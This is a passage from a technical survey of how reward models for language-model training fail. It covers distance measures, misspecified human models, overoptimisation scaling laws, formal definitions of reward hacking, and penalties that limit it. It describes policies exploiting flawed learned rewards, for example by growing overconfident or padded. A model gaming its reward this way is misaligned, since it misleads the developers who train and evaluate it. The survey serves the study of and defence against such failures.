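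Yet the response with the highest learned score has the worst possible true reward. A policy that always gives it loses the entire gap between the best and worst policies, so the bound can hold only if U is at least 1/0.002 = 500. With N responses, U must be at least about √N/2. For the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, this minimum is about 5 × 10²³⁴, so no measurable distance would be small enough to rule out total failure. The theorem still holds for text because the number of responses is finite, but it is almost uninformative.

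STARC allows other measures of size, and one of them avoids this growth. If the size of a list is its largest entry and the distance is half the largest difference, the example has a distance of 1, the maximum. For a single prompt, U then never needs to exceed 4, however many responses there are. But the distance depends on the worst error among all possible responses, and finding it requires checking them all.

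Sampling doesn't help with either version. A random sample of 10,000 responses would miss the bad one 99 per cent of the time, and the estimated distance would then be exactly 0. The Mirage reward depended on the same weakness. Gleave and colleagues note that any method that treats the reward as a black box can detect errors only on the transitions it samples, so they recommend broad coverage of plausible behaviour.

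A KL penalty can make such an error less harmful. If the reference policy gives all million responses equal probability and β = 1, the optimal policy for the learned reward gives the bad response about 4 times in a million. At β = 0.076, it gives that response half the time, although the distance between the rewards is still 0.002.

### Reward models for language

No published study appears to have applied EPIC or STARC to a reward model that scores text. The nearest case is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which rewards an agent for reaching a described goal. The reward comes from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a description. The paper compares these scores with a true reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Because both rewards depend only on the state reached, the EPIC distance reduces to a simple function of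 their correlation.

The calculation would take little compute for text. One could sample several responses to each prompt, subtract each prompt's mean score, and correlate the results from two reward models. However, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that distance measures are best suited to data sets that contain the true rewards. Nobody has true rewards to compare with for open-ended conversation.

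Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward model trained on a much larger set of human judgements as a stand-in for the true reward. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. But nobody could verify ε without the true reward. They also propose grouping reward models by distance, reasoning that a reward several methods arrive at independently is more likely to be right. The experiments on ensembles are a reason for caution, because reward models trained on the same comparisons also shared errors.

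### Inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person

STARC has so far been used mainly in theoretical work, to determine how far inverse reinforcement learning tolerates a wrong model of the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that people are sensitive to risk and discount the future hyperbolically rather than at a constant rate, neither of which the standard models allow for.

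Skalse and Abate (2022) counted a learned reward as correct if it was equivalent to the true one. Suppose the assumed model can explain the observed behaviour and would recover an equivalent reward if it were right. Then a wrong model is harmless exactly when the person behaves as it predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. For example, a learner that assumes the wrong temperature for a soft-optimal person gets the scale of the reward wrong but still ranks policies correctly.

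Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced equivalence with STARC distance, so that small errors no longer count as failures. For Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, the learned reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true reward exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. The table shows the consequences of particular mistakes.

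| Mistake | Tolerated? |
|---|---|
| Wrong temperature, by any amount | Yes |
| Wrong discount factor, by any amount | No |
| Wrong transition probabilities, by any amount | No |
| Small errors in the observed policy | No |

For the discount factor and the transition probabilities, "no" means that the learner can't guarantee even a distance below 0.5.

The two-step example shows that a tiny error in the discount factor can matter. The person discounts at 0.9 and prefers going right by 0.8. A learner that assumes 0.89 could explain this preference with a reward of 1 for going left, 179.8 for going right and −200 for leaving s1, because 179.8 − 0.89 × 200 = 1.8. At the correct discount factor, going right is worth 179.8 − 0.9 × 200 = −0.2 under this reward, so going left looks better. The learner has no evidence against such extreme values, because at its assumed discount factor they differ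 from the true rewards by little more than shaping. If it knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, the error in the preference could be at most 0.1, too little to reverse it.

Wrong transition probabilities cause the same kind of failure through redistribution, just as a change in the dynamics does.

Errors in the observed policy matter because very different rewards can produce almost the same behaviour. Suppose going right is worth 1.80. If going left were worth 1.79, a soft-optimal person with a temperature of 1 would go right 50.25 per cent of the time. If it were worth 1.81, the figure would be 49.75 per cent. The two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, but it would take about 160,000 observed choices to distinguish either from chance by two standard errors. This is less serious than it sounds, because choosing the wrong direction loses only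 0.01 of reward. That is a total loss under STARC because 0.01 is all there is to gain in this environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that STARC is a demanding standard and that other measures might permit weaker guarantees.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the reward, but it describes the necessary construction as too contrived to be likely in practice. Under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that the paper measures error by plain numerical distance and assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true.

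Much of the disagreement comes from that last assumption. The failures with the discount factor and the transition probabilities both arise because demonstrations don't fully determine the reward, so an assumption that removes this ambiguity also removes the failures. Lang and colleagues' proportional bound for errors in a judge's beliefs likewise covered only cases without ambiguity. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of candidate rewards, though that set must still contain the true reward. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), cited in Skalse and Abate's longer paper, wrong models of human behaviour could cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

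Plain text generation avoids two of the failures in the table. Its transitions are known exactly, and if the learner and the writer both leave out discounting, there is no discount factor to get wrong. Errors in the observed policy remain, because the learner sees only a sample of what people write.

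## What happens when a policy is trained on the learned reward

Developers check a reward model on existing responses, then use it to train a policy that will write different ones. The more training changes the policy, the less the original check shows about how accurately the reward model scores the policy's new responses. Training also usually stops well short of the optimum that most of the theorems describe. The regret bounds in the previous section allow for stopping early, but they guarantee almost nothing for text, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

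### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, so that they could calculate the "true" reward of any response. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, the score it gave kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. They call this overoptimisation.

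Two formulas fitted the gold reward well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain is

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). By the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and has disappeared at twice that value, which is four times the KL divergence. By the second, it disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

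Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random errors alone would not produce the decline. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring responses then selects equally for true reward and noise, so the true reward rises half as fast as the score but never falls. The real errors must therefore differ from this noise, for example by being larger among unusual responses with high scores.

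DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also suffers from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. Correcting the objective for response length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

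Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the result depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy at KL divergence K from the reference policy, chosen using M comparisons, can then gain at most

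σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact rewards of those responses could only pick the best, and the best of m normal draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Doubling this limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

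They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they chose the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, against 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than for the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples, and did not train a policy.

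The good fit is surprising because, when rewards are independent, a network can generalise only from the overlap between prompts that p describes. The theory also accounts for the peak but not the decline. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a learned reward equal to the expected true reward given the data. With that reward, a larger KL budget never lowers the expected true reward. So where the gold reward falls, the reward model must be scoring some responses higher than its data justify.

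### When no policy can exploit the difference

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether an imperfect reward could be completely safe to optimise. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that, in a finite MDP, two rewards can be unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. This follows from the geometric fact behind STARC, that expected return is a weighted sum of rewards and the possible weights form a solid shape.

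The result also holds for smaller sets of policies that still have "volume", such as all those within a fixed distance of optimal. In the tabular setting, if the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, the policies within a given KL divergence of it form such a set. A KL limit therefore doesn't make an imperfect reward unhackable.

With a finite set of policies, optimizing an imperfect learned reward can be guaranteed not to lower the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1, but its learned reward gives no credit for the kitchen. If each policy fixes which rooms the robot cleans, no switch that raises the learned reward can lower the true one, because skipping the kitchen loses at most 1 and each extra room that the learned reward counts adds 1. The guarantee fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose it switches from always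 cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half of the time, to cleaning only the attic, 60 per cent of the time. Its learned reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but its true reward falls from 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues state a theorem that, for any finite set of policies, some unhackable reward ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' expected visits to each state and action must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, any reward that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

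The policies that a neural network can represent fall between these cases. There are infinitely many of them, but a network with a few billion parameters can represent only a thin slice of the possible distributions over 10⁴⁷⁰ responses. That slice has no volume in this sense, so the impossibility theorem doesn't cover it. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets without volume allow unhackable rewards. They also concede that their definition of unhackability is strict, because it counts a harmful change of policy even if training would never make it.

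### Rewards that teach too slowly

A reward model can also fail because the policy hardly improves before training ends. For a tabular policy, the gradient of the expected reward for the entry of response y is

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward under π)

If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same score, every entry's gradient is close to zero, even if the scores are in the right order. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise any expected reward, including the expected true reward, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial variance to the power −1/3. Making the variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time 10 times longer.

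That theorem covers neural networks. Its proof has to show that the gradient starts small and stays small for some time. The constants depend on the network, the maximum response length and the weight of the KL penalty, so the theorem doesn't predict actual training times.

Two further theorems cover only tabular policies. The first shows that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can make it fast. The fast one scores a single good response much higher than the rest and can order all the others backwards. With N responses, it would then rank at most N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs correctly, a fraction of 2/N. The second shows that a reward model that makes training fast for one initial policy can make it arbitrarily slow for another, because the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to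 produce.

These two theorems require a tabular setting because it is harder to prove that training is fast than that it is slow. The bound on training time with the fast reward model is also inversely proportional to the initial probability of the good response. If that response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰, so the bound is almost uninformative for text. All three theorems also assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

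The experiments suggest that the conclusions hold more widely. The table describes some of the rewards that Razin and colleagues used to train their 2.8-billion-parameter policy, after putting them on the same scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
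| Learned from half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

In the first two passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training on learned rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. After one pass, the rise in true reward correlated with variance at 0.83, with accuracy on the policy's own responses at −0.28, and with an average of variance and accuracy at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, and the artificial reward in the last row is partly why the correlation with accuracy is negative.

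In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four published reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate. A reward model therefore needs both high variance and accuracy to train a policy well.

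### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

The first reward model in that table was the best at judging what the policy wrote, but a benchmark of existing responses would have ranked it last among the learned reward models. Earlier sections gave other cases in which benchmark scores poorly predicted how well the trained policy performed. Lamparth and colleagues cite another, a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

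In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models as judges that compare two short stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, provided the labels for the smaller judges and later rated the policies. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on existing stories more often than the verdict-only judges did.

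When the judges were used to train policies, the order usually reversed. In seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average difference was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons on the usual scale. In five of the eight settings, the 95 per cent interval for the difference was entirely above zero. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak rating by the end, by 130 points on average compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges.

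The same thing happened within a single training run of a reasoning judge, where an earlier version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent. The judge's size was a better guide to policy quality here than its accuracy, since a 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as verdict-only judges got larger, even at 14 billion parameters.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also differed in their training method. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger language model to compare policies on 80 prompts, it preferred the policy trained by the verdict-only judge 42 times, which is close to chance. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee good writing. In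 one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy trained by the verdict-only judge began with the same line.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are about equally good at selecting the best of 1,000 responses, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Their setup made prediction easier, because the validation pairs came from the policy being optimised and the loss also reflects the size of the gaps between scores. But the loss was still measured on responses from before optimisation.

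### Removing a bias or moving it

Developers who find that a reward model favours, say, long answers often correct the score and retest it on existing responses. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this test can't show whether the correction worked. The policy may exploit another flaw instead, which they call reward bias substitution, or the correction may go too far and remove something people value.

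In a simple example of the problem, a policy can respond to a single prompt with a good answer, a padded one or an overconfident one, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reward model gives them 1, 2 and 1.5, so it overrates both worse answers. A developer subtracts 2 from the padded answer's learned reward to correct the bias towards length. The table shows the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1, before and after the correction, for two reference policies.

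| Reference probabilities (good, padded, overconfident) | True reward before and after | Overconfident answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.62, 0.78 | 5%, 11% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.34, 0.18 | 36%, 74% |

The correction helps with the first reference policy and hurts with the second. But any test on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in both cases, because the answers, their true rewards and their scores are the same.

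Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from test responses can reliably predict how correcting a learned reward will affect the policy trained on it, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference policy. The old score, the corrected score, the true reward and the measured features have the same joint distribution over the test responses in all four, so no such score can distinguish them. In the first case, the correction succeeds cleanly. In the second, the true reward rises but the policy also shifts towards another flaw. In the third, the policy shifts in this way with no gain in true reward, and in the fourth, the correction goes too far. The proof uses rewards that are linear in normally distributed features, but one such construction is enough to rule out a test that always works.

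The theorem concerns test responses that are fixed independently of the reference policy. If the responses came from the reference policy, a tester could in principle reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do, much as Aouad and colleagues did. With finite data, this fails when most of the weight falls on responses too rare to appear in the sample.

A second theorem gives a sufficient condition for identifying which of the four outcomes occurred. The tester trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measures the change in true reward and in every other undesirable feature on the policies' own outputs. The proof is short because these changes define the outcomes. The theorem requires a complete list of the undesirable features, access to the true reward and policies that have reached the KL-regularised optimum.

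Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 for every 100 tokens in a response, and ran each version with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
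| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction worked. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the untrained model's levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, and that reward models score confident answers higher. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since a model that writes less may also do less reasoning before it answers.

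They also tested a published method that removes the overall correlation between score and length. On one benchmark, it reduced the average size of this correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared only responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for training, four of the five now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original correlation. With one reward model, choosing the best of several answers to school mathematics problems became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

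Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the failure appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the method. Another twelve reported that the trained policy improved but did not track whether other biases grew. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward.

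### Staying close to the reference policy

The KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty let the policy reach a higher learned score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues varied the equivalent parameter in DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, and the weakest setting gave the highest gold rating.

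Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence instead. If a policy gives a complete response y probability π(y) and the base policy gives it π₀(y), this divergence is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over the base policy's responses. They assume that the learned reward has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and they count a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. They prove that the learned reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy.

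The bound follows from splitting the learned reward into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated error. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, the error has a variance of 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to π can raise the average error by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in learned reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

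In the earlier example, one bad response among a million equally likely ones has a score that is much too high. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of only 13.8 from the reference policy but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. The correlation is 0.999992, so the penalty term is 4, while the learned reward rises by 3. The formula therefore guarantees that the true reward falls by at most 1, which is exactly how much it falls.

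This guarantee does not require a tabular setting or an exact optimum, but it weakens quickly as more responses are sampled. With a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores, it ensures an improvement of at least 0.66 standard deviations for the best of 16 responses, but it no longer ensures any improvement for the best of 64. Using it also requires knowing the correlation, or a lower bound on it, and being able to estimate the divergence.

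For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to differences in how often the two policies visit each state and action, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. They estimate the divergence with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. In simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF, penalising differences in visits gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the weight of the penalty than the KL version and often gave better results. If a complete response counts as one action, penalising differences in visits is the same as penalising differences in actions, so only the choice of divergence matters.

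### Distrusting unfamiliar responses

Penalties on the whole policy also discourage responses that are unusual because they are very good. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of individual responses that appear atypical. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical responses. The network's prediction error tends to be larger for unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of this error from each response's score before choosing the best of N responses.

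The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, first with the best number of candidates and then with 512. The small network learned only from responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (general reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model minus error | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
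| Smallest error only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The correction prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and some of it elsewhere. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, picking the most typical response without the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward model. Much of the benefit there seems to come from avoiding a poor reward model.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, their method's advantage over ordinary best-of-N selection grows at least in proportion to √(log N). As N increases, the gap in true reward between its choice and the best candidate becomes negligible relative to the best candidate's reward. The theorem assumes that responses are independent random vectors and that the true reward is a linear function of them. It also places conditions on the policy, the learned reward and both networks. Yu and colleagues call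 these assumptions "necessarily somewhat strong". The method also relies on bad responses looking unfamiliar, so it may miss a flaw common in typical responses, such as unnecessary length.

### Testing the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by using it either to select the best of several responses or to guide a short training run. They advise testing with at least two reference policies, because a correction that works for one can fail for another. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness.

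This avoids testing responses that differ from those the policy produces, but someone still has to judge the new responses correctly. That is feasible for factual questions with known answers. For open-ended writing, the two automatic judges that Raychev and colleagues used did not clearly agree on which policy was better. People with limited time can also approve wrong answers more often after the policy is trained than before. The test detects only the biases on the tester's list, and Lamparth and colleagues found no paper in their survey that had measured confidence on a trained policy's outputs.
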